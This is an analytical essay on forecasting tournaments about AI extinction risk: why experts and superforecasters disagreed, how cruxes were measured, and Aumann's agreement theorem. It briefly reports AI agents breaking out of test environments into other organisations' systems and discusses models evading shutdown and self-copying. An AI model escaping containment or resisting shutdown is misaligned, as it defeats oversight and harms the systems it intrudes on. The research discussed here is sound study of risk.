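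The groups were somewhat closer on catastrophe, where their medians differ by a factor of 5.6, compared with 8 for extinction. Dividing each group's extinction median by its catastrophe median suggests that AI experts expected about one in four AI catastrophes to end in extinction, and superforecasters about one in six. A ratio of medians is only a rough guide to what individuals believed, but the groups seem to disagree mostly about whether AI will kill hundreds of millions of people at all, and less about whether almost everyone would die if it did.

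These figures are easy to confuse with the tournament's totals for all causes. Experts put the total risk of extinction by 2100 at 6%, and superforecasters put it at 1%. For catastrophe, their totals were 20% and 9%. The experts' 6% equals the AI experts' first-stage median for AI alone, and even Karger gives 6% and 1% as the figures for AI at one point in Rodriguez and Harris's interview.

Nuclear experts put the chance of extinction by nuclear war at 0.5% and superforecasters put it at 0.07%, a sevenfold gap that is nearly the same as the one for AI. On extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, both groups gave about 0.004%, so the experts did not inflate every small probability. Astral Codex Ten notes the same pattern in the easier questions. Where there were good historical data, for instance on how often the World Health Organization declares an emergency, both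 groups extrapolated and reached similar answers, but they disagreed about events that have never happened.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. Karger suggests that they may see the world as fragile, or may think that AI will make biological and nuclear dangers worse. But some people may just be gloomier than others, or write larger numbers whenever a question frightens them. Karger says he can't separate these explanations. If an AI expert's estimate reflects a lifelong view of how well institutions cope with danger, it depends less on their knowledge of AI than their job title suggests.

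### How little the groups moved

Between the first stage and the last, the gap between the medians shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, which Karger describes as about a halving. The change was small in relative terms, with the experts' median falling from 12 times the superforecasters' to 8 times. In log-odds, the gap went from 2.5 to 2.1. If each further tournament shrank it by the same proportion, it would take about six more to bring the medians within a factor of two of each other.

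Both groups lowered their estimates, which is also odd. The experts' estimates fell by 0.7 in log-odds, and the superforecasters', which started far lower, fell by 0.3. If the two sides had been persuading each other, the superforecasters should have raised theirs. Perhaps the sceptics had better arguments, or something outside the tournament made everyone a little less worried. Karger mentions the news at the time as a possible cause.

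He also warns against trusting the statistics. The convergence on AI extinction has a p-value below 0.05, which means that chance would produce a change that large less than one time in twenty if the forecasts were independent. But teammates had been reading each other's arguments for months, so one persuasive person could have moved several forecasts at once. One participant remembers a team of about a dozen, and if that was typical, the tournament had only about 14 separate conversations.

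The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, published two in the summer of 2024, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Their summary, as quoted in *Deep Analysis*, makes the related criticism that the organisers did not estimate how far the forecasts depended on one another, and also objects that the confidence intervals fail to capture the uncertainty. The organisers calculated these intervals by resampling the answers, which shows how much the median might change with a different sample of similar people. An interval around 0.38% could therefore be narrow even if every forecaster was very unsure. Both criticisms weaken the evidence that the groups moved closer, without giving any reason to think that they moved closer than the medians suggest.

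The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later found the two groups about equally accurate overall on 38 near-term questions, so it isn't obvious that either group should have deferred to the other.

### Whether dropout hid the convergence

Half the experts left before the end, which could have distorted the comparison in two ways. Suppose four of nine experts say 1% and five say 6%, so the median is 6%. If three of those who said 6% leave and the organisers count only those who remain, the median falls to 1% although nobody has changed their mind. But if the organisers keep the last forecasts of people who left, those people will seem to have heard all the arguments without changing their minds. According to a passage quoted in *Deep Analysis*, the published paper includes dropouts' data "in relevant analyses", so the second distortion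 may have occurred.

Karger thinks dropout is a big problem for measuring changes of belief but a small one for the final forecasts. He thinks most of the people who left would not have updated much anyway. That is a guess, since those people stopped answering, and the Unjournal's evaluators wanted a proper analysis of the possible bias. According to the same comparison, the published version has less on the subject than the 2023 report.

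Too few superforecasters dropped out, though, to matter much. Their upper quartile was 1%, so even if all 17 who left would have ended above 1%, most of the group would still have been at or below it. The median therefore could not have risen past 1%, a third of the AI experts' 3%. Dropout could have mattered more for the experts, since half of them left. The missing experts might have come all the way down to the superforecasters' median, but only if they were far more open to persuasion than the experts who stayed, and there is no sign that they were.

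### Who was in the room

About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters said they had attended an effective altruism meetup. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members regard AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity. Recruiting through professional networks probably raised the experts' share, and Karger concedes that the experts were younger than people might expect.

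This could explain why the experts began with higher estimates. It could also explain why the AI experts were so divided, if the sample mixed people from the movement with people who had hardly thought about extinction. It is a weaker explanation for why four months of argument changed so little, because people with ties to the movement would also have to be unusually hard to persuade, or their opponents would have to discount whatever they said.

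Karger suspects that some of the most worried experts skipped the tournament because they were too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend some 50 hours forecasting them. Three superforecasters told him they would not take part because they thought there was nothing to the risks. If many others declined for the same reasons, the tournament left out people at both extremes of opinion, and the full range of opinion is even wider than the range of forecasts.

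Another suggestion, from a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, is that the experts who signed up may have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone. Spending months in a forecasting tournament is a strange decision for a scientist with a full-time job, though it is normal for a superforecaster. The commenter proposed personality tests and a comparison group of academics from unrelated fields. Without those, almost the only evidence for this theory is the high dropout rate among experts, and people with full-time jobs have other reasons to leave.

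### Too many questions and too little conversation

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought the organisers had asked people to persuade each other on too many questions, 59 in all. In the account that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he says he would have preferred to concentrate on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. The organisers instead asked people to focus on at least 15 assigned questions and encouraged them to look at more. Karger now agrees that there should have been fewer questions.

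A participant who spent fifty hours on the 59 questions would have had about 51 minutes for each, including the time to read what teammates had written. One participant said that a single initial forecast about pandemics had taken about 90 minutes. He also recalled waiting more than a week for feedback on most of his notes, by which time he had forgotten the details and had to rely on what he had written. His teammates' notes often seemed hasty and were hard to read.

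Another participant said he had had many conversations in which both people learned something, but could not remember one in a comment thread where people reply days apart. He had wanted to set up calls. Karger, who read along as an administrator, found some of the exchanges excellent and others like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". Karger remembers one exchange in which an expert based a forecast on the estimates in *The Precipice*, a book by the philosopher Toby Ord. A superforecaster replied that this was one philosopher's opinion and no evidence at all, and they got no further.

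These complaints are believable, but they imply that people who put in more effort should have changed their views more. The institute found that few minds changed "even among the most active participants". McCluskey himself thought that discussion had mostly stopped being productive after a couple of weeks, which suggests that more months of it would not have helped. The organisers later ran a smaller project on AI alone, in which people spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours, and Karger reports very little convergence there either.

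One commenter wondered whether strong team identities had made both sides stubborn, since experts and superforecasters spent a whole stage in separate groups before they met. But the participant who had waited a week for feedback said he never developed anything close to a connection with his teammates, most of whom were anonymous usernames to him. Team loyalty also can't explain why AI experts disagreed so much with one another.

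However, people who feel no loyalty to their team may still be loyal to a position they have already defended. In the Delphi method, which inspired the tournament, experts give anonymous estimates over several rounds and see a controlled summary of the others' reasons between rounds. The XPT showed participants each other's forecasts earlier than many Delphi exercises do, and did not guarantee anonymity after the first stage. The 2025 paper, in a passage quoted by *Deep Analysis*, acknowledges that this may have been a mistake, because people find it easier to change their minds in private. Usernames give only partial privacy, since everyone on the team can see when the person using one changes position.

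The briefing material is a less likely explanation for the disagreement. It listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were 5%, and the Unjournal's evaluators asked whether participants had anchored on such figures. If everyone had been drawn towards 5%, the forecasts should have been closer together, so the true disagreement would be larger than the recorded one. The list could have widened the gap only if it influenced one group more than the other. The experts' first-stage median of 6% was close to the listed figures, while the superforecasters' was 0.5%. But many of the experts would have known the earlier estimates before they read the briefing, and some may have reached similar estimates for the same reasons.

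The answer format may also have affected the estimates. The public's estimates fell sharply when the organisers changed the format, but the organisers have not run the same test on the tournament's participants.

### The organisers' explanation

Karger and colleagues suggest a psychological explanation in their 2025 paper in the *International Journal of Forecasting*. They say the result would be puzzling if participants were Bayesian agents, who revise their probabilities by the correct amount whenever they meet new evidence. It is less puzzling if participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and did so more freely when they were at less risk of being publicly proved wrong. They face that risk when they forecast next year's AI spending, which can soon be checked, but not when they forecast events in 2100.

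Two findings fit this account. People who believed strongly in AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated other people's long-range forecasts.

Honest disagreement could also produce the first finding. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger says that a flat line and the beginning of an exponential curve look much alike. A person who expects AI to become dangerous after decades of accelerating progress would give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. A person who has stopped worrying about being checked would do the same, so we can't distinguish the two from their forecasts alone.

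Overestimating other people's worry is better evidence of a mistake, because those people's forecasts are known and the guesses about them were wrong. The overestimation is consistent with the original report, in which participants who were good at predicting others' forecasts (those with high "intersubjective accuracy") gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Among the fifth of superforecasters who were best at this, the median probability of extinction from AI was 0.088%, less than a quarter of the median for all superforecasters.

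Some of this may come from measuring errors in percentage points when the estimates are skewed. Suppose that everyone assumes others think as they do, and the figure to be guessed is the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. Someone who believes and guesses 0.01% is too low by a factor of 38 but misses by less than 0.4 percentage points, while someone who believes and guesses 14% is too high by about the same factor and misses by nearly 14 points. The sceptic looks like a much better judge of other people's views, although both made the same error. Scoring in log-odds would treat them about equally. Even if the worried participants really were worse at predicting others' views, that bears only indirectly on whether AI is dangerous.

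Whether a forecast counts as extreme also depends on the scale. In percentage points, only a high forecast can be extreme, but in log-odds, 0.0001% is further from 1% than 12% is. Sceptics who looked only for reassuring evidence would end up with numbers very close to zero, which would hardly stand out in percentage points. The confirmation-seeking account ought to apply to both sides, so it gives no reason to prefer the lower estimates.

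Distant feedback also can't fully explain the lack of convergence. Nobody will be held to a forecast of natural extinction by 2100 either, yet the experts and superforecasters agreed almost exactly on that risk, probably because data on past asteroid impacts left them little room to choose their evidence. With AI, each side could pick a history that suited its view. McCluskey found that many superforecasters regarded recent AI progress as the same hype that had led to earlier disappointments, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

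His story partly supports the organisers, since people seeking confirmation would be expected to refuse to look closely. But he also blames the setting and himself. He had spent so long among people who took AI seriously that he was unprepared to explain why it was underrated, and he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning among the experts he met. His one clear success was with a person who found it deeply mysterious how an AI could understand cause and effect. McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of causation, and the man began to think the problem might be solvable. This suggests that a specific argument could remove a doubt, though McCluskey suspected that behind it were others they never discussed.

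The organisers went back to a few of the forecasters in May 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had changed the public conversation about AI. Astral Codex Ten reports that most of them kept their forecasts. They may have been protecting their earlier answers. They may also have thought, reasonably, that more capable chatbots are evidence about when powerful AI will arrive, but much weaker evidence about whether it will kill everyone.

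## What the two sides disagree about

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller project, on AI alone, to find out why worried and unworried forecasters disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, calls the project an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents show that they can state each other's views fairly and then agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, 11 people who thought AI very unlikely to destroy humanity worked with 11 who thought it might well do so.

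The organisers considered four explanations for the disagreement. The two sides might not have engaged properly with each other's arguments. They might disagree about what will happen by 2030, or about what will happen over a longer period. Or they might see the world differently in ways that go beyond AI.

### Who took part and how far they moved

The organisers chose the sceptics from tournament participants who had put the probability of AI extinction by 2100 below 1% and had stood out for careful reasoning and cooperation. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. To form the concerned group, the organisers started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. They then looked more widely for AI safety researchers, and for generalists who knew about AI, whom they expected to put the probability above 10%. Because the organisers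 picked people for disagreeing, comparing the groups can help explain why such people disagree, but it can't show how divided experts are in general.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined more narrowly than usual. The definition covered only human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or yearly output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. A future in which billions of people lived under the control of machines would not count.

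The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The sceptics had extra reading on AI risk, and most of them attended three question sessions with specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they had to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes.

The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The ratio between the two medians fell from 250 to 167. The discussion caused only part of this small change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three gave the political reaction to AI that spring as the reason, and only one cited a better understanding of a relevant question, which was how often other species had died out after humans arose. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered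 them and one corrected a typing error.

The sceptics also disagreed with one another. Their final estimates ranged from one in a million to 2%, a factor of 20,000, which is far larger than the ratio between the two groups' medians.

### Whether they had understood each other

After the tournament, critics suggested that the superforecasters had never fully understood the case for worrying about AI. To check this, the organisers asked everyone at the end of the new project for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned participants described the sceptics' case much as the sceptics did, saying that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, that killing everyone is hard, that the arguments for danger are mostly theoretical, and that people would have time to respond. The sceptics described the concerned side's case nearly as well, citing the speed of progress, commercial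 pressure to be careless, and the difficulty of alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend).

A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the concerned group's list began with the claim that survival would require many things to go right, but the sceptics' summary of that list left it out. The omission could matter a great deal. With five independent conditions, each with a 50% chance, the risk is 3% if disaster requires all five and 97% if safety does. However, Rosenberg and colleagues quote only one participant who made this argument, so its absence from the sceptics' summary is weak evidence of a misunderstanding.

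A person can summarise an argument without seeing why others find it convincing, and some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them. Still, most people in both groups were satisfied with their opponents, and the project removed several faults of the tournament, such as slow written exchanges and too many subjects, so poor engagement now looks like a weak explanation for the disagreement.

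Scientists in other fields don't often abandon their positions in such projects either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported that they had not, and 41% gave answers classed as "complicated". Some of those scientists had run new studies together. Nobody can run an experiment on extinction by 2100, so the forecasters had less evidence that could change their minds.

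People who haven't heard the arguments before may react differently. At the Harvard event in March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes and then talked for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a physicist who raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the risk estimates that 89 of about 180 attendees gave before and after the event. Their mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 left them unchanged.

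Newcomers to the subject changed their answers the most. Of the 15 people who had known a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. People at every level of familiarity had started with similar estimates, so lower starting points do not explain why newcomers' answers changed more.

This is a much weaker test of discussion than the collaboration. The audience had chosen to attend, only one side had an advocate on stage, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with him. Soares and Kestin also wrote the study. It shows that a persuasive speaker can change the views of an interested audience, at least briefly. But if arguments mostly persuade people who are new to them, eight weeks of debate among people who already know the main arguments would change their views little, whichever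 side is right.

### How to measure a crux

The second explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. If so, learning what happened would bring their views closer. The organisers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and the organisers turned the best into forecasting questions.

For each question, participants gave the probability of the event and the probability of existential catastrophe if it happened. The organisers then calculated the probability of catastrophe if the event did not happen. They could do this because the two conditional estimates, weighted by the probability of each outcome, must average to the person's present estimate. Suppose someone puts the probability of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and she would raise her estimate to 28% if it did. Her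 estimate if it did not must then be 15.7%, because 0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 20%.

A question's value of information is the amount of uncertainty that its answer would remove on average. The measure of uncertainty is −p log p − (1−p) log(1−p), which is zero when p is 0% or 100% and highest at 50%. In the example, the answer would remove about 2% of her uncertainty, while knowing the outcome for certain would remove all of it. A question scores well only if a person thinks either answer is plausible and would change their mind because of it. The sceptics' median would rise to 1.3% if AI killed people in two separate incidents with growing death tolls, but they thought this so unlikely that the question had almost no value of information for them.

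A second measure, the value of discrimination, shows how much closer together an answer would bring two people. The question that did best on it asked whether, by the end of 2030, METR (an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities) or a similar body would conclude that the most advanced models can devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being switched off when operating "in the wild". Counting both of its versions, this was the best question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The next best question came first for only seven.

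Rosenberg and colleagues work through the numbers for one typical pair, using aliases.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estimate of existential catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Probability that evaluators reach this conclusion | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Estimate if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Estimate if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

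The gap would widen if the answer were yes and narrow if it were no. The organisers combined the pair's two probabilities of a yes by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which gives 22.2%. Weighting the two possible gaps by that probability gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, a reduction of about one point. The published reduction is slightly larger, at 1.2 points or 5.35%, because the organisers calculated the percentage on a logarithmic scale and then applied it to the gap in percentage points.

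Nearly all of the expected narrowing between the pair would come from Yael worrying less if the finding has not been made by 2030.

### Why one question could not close the gap

The gap closes by only one point out of 22.7 mostly because of the arithmetic, rather than a failure to find the right question. Nobody can coherently expect new evidence to move their estimate in a particular direction on average, because then they should change the estimate now. If Blake and Yael agreed on how likely the evaluators' conclusion was, each one's estimate would stay the same on average, and the expected gap would still be at least 22.7 points.

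The expected gap between Yael and Blake shrinks only because they disagree about how likely the conclusion is. Yael's probability for it is 9.3 percentage points above the combined figure, and her estimate of catastrophe would be 11.1 points higher if the conclusion were reached than if it were not. Multiplying 0.093 by 11.1 gives the expected reduction of about one point. Blake's estimate would change too little to noticeably affect this result.

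Answering a single question could close most of a large gap between two people's estimates only if they disagreed about almost nothing else. Rosenberg and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which one person puts the chance of extinction at 1% and another at 40%. Both would go to 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and both would fall below 1% if it did not, but the first thinks such growth has a 1% chance and the second 44%. By 2030 they would agree almost completely. The real participants disagreed about many things, and most of the years in which AI could cause a catastrophe lie after 2030. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% also can't consistently believe there is more than a one in ten chance that it will ever rise to 1%.

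The actual change could be large even if the expected change is small. If evaluators did find the capabilities, the median sceptic would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, while the median concerned participant would stay near 25%. The gap between them would hardly change in percentage points, but it would fall from 5.8 to 3.5 in log-odds.

### Which questions mattered, and to whom

Some popular topics were useless as cruxes. The typical member of either group would not change their estimate after learning whether the US economy had grown by 4% a year, or whether the government required testing of AI systems before release. Some participants took strong growth as a sign that people could control powerful AI, and others took it as a sign that dangerous AI was coming. Across both groups, ten people thought growth above 15% in a single year by 2070 would mean more risk, eight thought it would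 mean less, and four thought it would make no difference.

Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would put AI extinction at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, one of them Soares, would halve their estimates. Most of the sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers said it would not affect them at all, so it would be expected to push the groups further apart. Changing one's mind because peers did could be herd behaviour, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people would assume their trusted peers had learned something new.

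In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for more informative questions by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters about which reasonably likely events would change their estimates of AI extinction. Some events depended on earlier ones, so the answers formed branching trees. The researchers turned these into 75 questions, which eight superforecasters then forecast. The 2030 questions they compared with the most popular AI questions on two public forecasting sites were on average nine times as informative.

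The best questions described concrete harm. The top question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response, and its answer would remove 6.3% of the forecasters' uncertainty on average. The next best, at 3.6%, was whether AI systems would deprive many people of their rights or property, for instance by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. Whether a machine would pass a well-known version of the Turing test, a test of humanlike conversation, scored only 0.27%. A likely reason is that even sceptics expect machines to become very capable, so another impressive ability would not contradict them, but an AI that had already killed many people would contradict the belief that society responds to danger in time.

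The public sites had not chosen their questions as indicators of extinction, which makes the ninefold advantage less impressive. The eight forecasters were also relatively sceptical, so their answers show what would inform sceptics. The experts cared more about questions on alignment. Even the best question left about 94% of the forecasters' uncertainty unresolved.

*The rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* praises the adversarial collaboration for naming cruxes, but says its author could not use them to update a model of the world. This criticism is fair for most of the project's 33 short questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each and gave only brief reasons, so a score shows that an answer would change someone's mind but not why.

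### The leading crux in late 2026

The question about evaluators stays open until the end of 2030. By autumn 2026, AI agents had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' computer systems, and METR had investigated one such case. These events went some way towards a yes, but that answer requires an evaluator to conclude that the most advanced models have all three abilities.

People may well dispute whether a particular finding qualifies. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement found parts of the criteria confusing and thought one criterion was much harder to meet than the others. A sceptic in the project also warned that the answer to whether models have the abilities might be "Yes, but only barely", and added that a yes would probably lead people to strengthen their safeguards.

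The published forecasts date from 2023, so they cannot show whether either group has changed its mind since. But they record how participants said they would change their estimates. If evaluators reach the conclusion, a typical sceptic who still says 0.1% will have to explain why it didn't change their estimate. If 2030 passes without it, a typical concerned participant should lower their estimate slightly, from 25% to about 23%.

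### Different expectations for the next thousand years

Both groups thought that by 2100 AI would probably outperform humans at mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The sceptics put the chance at 90% and the concerned group at 88%. They disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045. The median sceptic said 2450, and three of the 11 sceptics said never.

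The sceptics gave several reasons for the long delay. They expected that some important tasks would still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars, and that machines would take much longer to master the physical world than mental work. Some doubted that society would deploy powerful AI widely even if it existed. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist but not be widely deployed by 2100, while the median concerned participant gave 4%.

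At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. Besides extinction, these included AI halving the human population or making life so bad that people rated it below 4 out of 10 on average.

| Period | Concerned: median | Sceptics: median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
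| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

The sceptics' medians for separate periods do not add up to their median for the whole, which can happen with medians. Rosenberg and colleagues take the figures as substantial evidence that the groups disagree less over long periods and about a wider range of harms. Widening the range of harms narrowed the gap more than lengthening the period did. For the period before 2100, the groups' medians differed by a factor of 167 for existential catastrophe, but by a factor of less than five for the broader set of harms. Extending the deadline to 3023 then closed the remaining gap.

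The groups agree that AI may do great harm, but they do not necessarily agree about extinction. Their largest disagreement for 2100 was over whether AI would deliberately cause extinction. The concerned group gave this a 12% chance and the sceptics 0.02%. Only part of the dispute is over how hard it would be to kill the last survivors, because the groups also disagreed about whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity. The concerned group's median for that was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%.

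Nobody has shown that people can forecast anything a thousand years ahead, and several participants said this about their own long-range estimates. Participants may have written 30% or 40% partly because they had little idea. But the disagreement over dates still helps explain the low estimates for 2100. Someone who expects humans to remain in charge until 2450 has little reason to expect extinction this century, even if they find the longer future alarming.

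### Whether worldview or temperament explains the rest

The groups also relied on different precedents. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, so they thought sudden human extinction was unlikely. The concerned group pointed to the extinction of other large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems.

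Commenters on the institute's summary disagreed about how to interpret this. One pointed out that it counts as a difference in worldview only if the concerned group also trusts such arguments on other subjects. Another thought that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on such arguments, because they must explain how it would happen, while a sceptic can simply point to the past. A commenter replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, however good the excuse for making them, and that failing to persuade clever people with good forecasting records is strong evidence that an argument isn't good enough. This is the sceptics' best case, though it assumes that skill at short-range forecasting carries over to a very different question.

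Some evidence suggests that the two sides differ in temperament. The sceptics spent more time on each question, met more deadlines and answered more emails, so the organisers suggest that they may be more conscientious. Early reviewers suspected that the concerned group might be more open to new experiences. The organisers did not test either idea, and their recruitment could have produced the difference in conscientiousness. They chose the sceptics from people who had already done good work in a long tournament, but did not require this of the concerned participants.

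The estimates reflect more than temperament, because the more anxious group did not give higher probabilities to every kind of harm. The sceptics gave a 4% chance that human misuse of AI would cause a large fall in well-being by 2100, while the more anxious group gave 2%. Many sceptics also considered their own low estimates of extinction risk worrying. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

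Both sides can therefore recognise the sources of their disagreement, which are how quickly capable AI would gain control of events, whether it would acquire goals that lead it to kill everyone, how hard killing everyone would be, and how well society would respond. Someone can hold consistent views on all these points and still be wrong. Temperament may also influence how much a person trusts an argument without precedent, which affects their view on each point. The collaboration is good evidence that the estimates express real differences in belief, but much weaker evidence that either group's beliefs are accurate, since neither group could show the other where it had gone wrong.

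## Whether rational people can stay far apart

After eight weeks of discussion, the median sceptic in the adversarial collaboration put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.12% and the median concerned participant put it at 20%. Either some of these people reasoned badly, or people who reason well can still disagree this much. Probability theory has exact rules for updating an estimate on new evidence, but much looser rules for choosing the starting estimate.

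### How shared evidence moves two estimates

Let H be the hypothesis that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and let E be a piece of evidence. The probability of H given E, or P(H|E), equals P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E). The probability that H is false given E has the same form, P(E|not H) × P(not H) / P(E). Dividing one by the other cancels P(E) and leaves Bayes' rule in its odds form:

P(H|E) / P(not H|E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E|H) / P(E|not H)]

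In words, the odds after seeing the evidence (the posterior odds) equal the odds before seeing it (the prior odds) times the likelihood ratio.

A probability of 0.12% corresponds to odds of about 0.0012, and 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25, which are 208 times as large. If two people who hold these probabilities see the same evidence and agree on its likelihood ratio, they multiply their odds by the same number, so one person's odds remain 208 times the other's.

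| Likelihood ratio of the shared evidence | Sceptic | Concerned | Gap in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None yet | 0.12% | 20% | 19.9 |
| 2 | 0.24% | 33.3% | 33.1 |
| 100 | 10.7% | 96.2% | 85.4 |
| 10,000 | 92.3% | 99.96% | 7.6 |
| 1/100 | 0.0012% | 0.25% | 0.25 |

Evidence with a ratio of 100 would be extraordinary, yet it would leave these two people much further apart in percentage points than before. An observer might think the evidence had polarised them, although both had followed the rule exactly. Evidence of danger would need a ratio of about 7,500 to bring them within ten points of each other. Mildly reassuring evidence, with a ratio of 0.45, would bring them equally close because two small percentages are never many points apart, but the sceptic's odds would still be 208 times lower than the other person's.

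Two careful people can therefore stay far apart for as long as the evidence stays weak, but weak evidence explains the gap only if they started with different estimates. Two people who start with the same estimate and see the same weak evidence will still agree afterwards. If each has private evidence instead, the likelihood ratios of that evidence must differ by a factor of 208 to produce this gap, and they could close it by telling each other what they know.

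### Aumann's theorem

The game theorist Robert Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior and their estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal, even if they have different information. Having the same prior means that they would give the same probabilities if they had the same information. Common knowledge means that both know the two estimates, each knows that the other knows them, and so on. Two people who tell each other their estimates and trust each other meet this condition.

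To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that the sceptic's estimate is 0.12% and the concerned person's is 20%. Take the set of all situations that they cannot jointly rule out. The sceptic's private information divides this set into parts, and her estimate is 0.12% in every part, so it must also be 0.12% for the whole set. The concerned person's information divides the set differently, but his estimate is 20% in every part and therefore for the whole set. Since they have the same prior, they must have the same estimate for the whole set, which contradicts the assumption that they disagree.

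Rational people can know each other's estimates and still disagree. Aumann shows this with an abstract example, which can be restated with cards. Someone draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and asks Maya and Leon how likely it is to be either the 1 or the 4. Maya learns only whether the card is in the lower pair or the upper pair, and Leon learns only whether it is the 4. The card is the 1, so Maya says one half and Leon, who can rule out only the 4, says one third. Each could have worked out the other's answer in advance. But as far as Leon knew, the card might have been the 3, in which case Maya could not have ruled out the 4 and would not have known his answer. If Maya had learned that the card was in the upper pair, hearing Leon say "one third" would have told her it was the 3, and her estimate would have dropped to zero. She instead repeats "one half", so Leon rules out the 3 and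 moves to one half as well.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) proved in *We Can't Disagree Forever* that two people who repeatedly tell each other their estimates, without giving reasons, will eventually agree if they have a common prior and each has only finitely many possible states of information. They may repeat the same conflicting estimates for any number of rounds before suddenly agreeing, but such delays are rare. In almost all cases, the first exchange takes both people straight to the estimate they would have reached by sharing all their evidence. A delay of this kind therefore probably doesn't explain why the tournament's forecasters didn't move much in four months.

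Lack of time doesn't excuse the disagreement either. In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, the economists Cowen and Hanson (2004) cite a result by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that after two ideal reasoners exchange about a thousand bits, the chance that they still differ by more than ten percentage points is below 10%. A thousand bits is roughly 20 words of plain text, and the tournament's participants wrote more than five million words.

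### Which assumptions the forecasters break

Estimates of 0.12% and 20% remained after the discussion, so at least one of the theorem's assumptions must be false for these forecasters. A lack of common knowledge is probably not the main problem, because participants in the collaboration met on video calls and summarised each other's views. Cowen and Hanson also report that the theorem tolerates some doubt, so if two people think there is only a small chance that they have misunderstood each other, their estimates can differ only slightly.

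Trust is harder to establish. Aumann noted that people who respect each other's intelligence may still suspect each other of systematic bias. A sceptic who thinks AI safety work attracts worried people may attribute a safety researcher's estimate of 20% to worry. But Cowen and Hanson point out that the reliability of each person's judgment is another factual question, and that people who disagree ought to pool what they know about it. In their example, two witnesses disagree about a passing car and one is short-sighted, so both should give more weight to the witness with better eyesight.

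An estimate alone also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. In another of Aumann's examples, people estimate the chance that a coin will land heads on the next toss, starting with no idea of its bias. Someone who has seen one toss come up heads will say two thirds, and so will someone who has seen three heads and a tail. The listener can't tell whether the estimate is based on one toss or four. Aumann's theorem implies that further exchanges would eventually resolve this, but only if the two people have a common prior.

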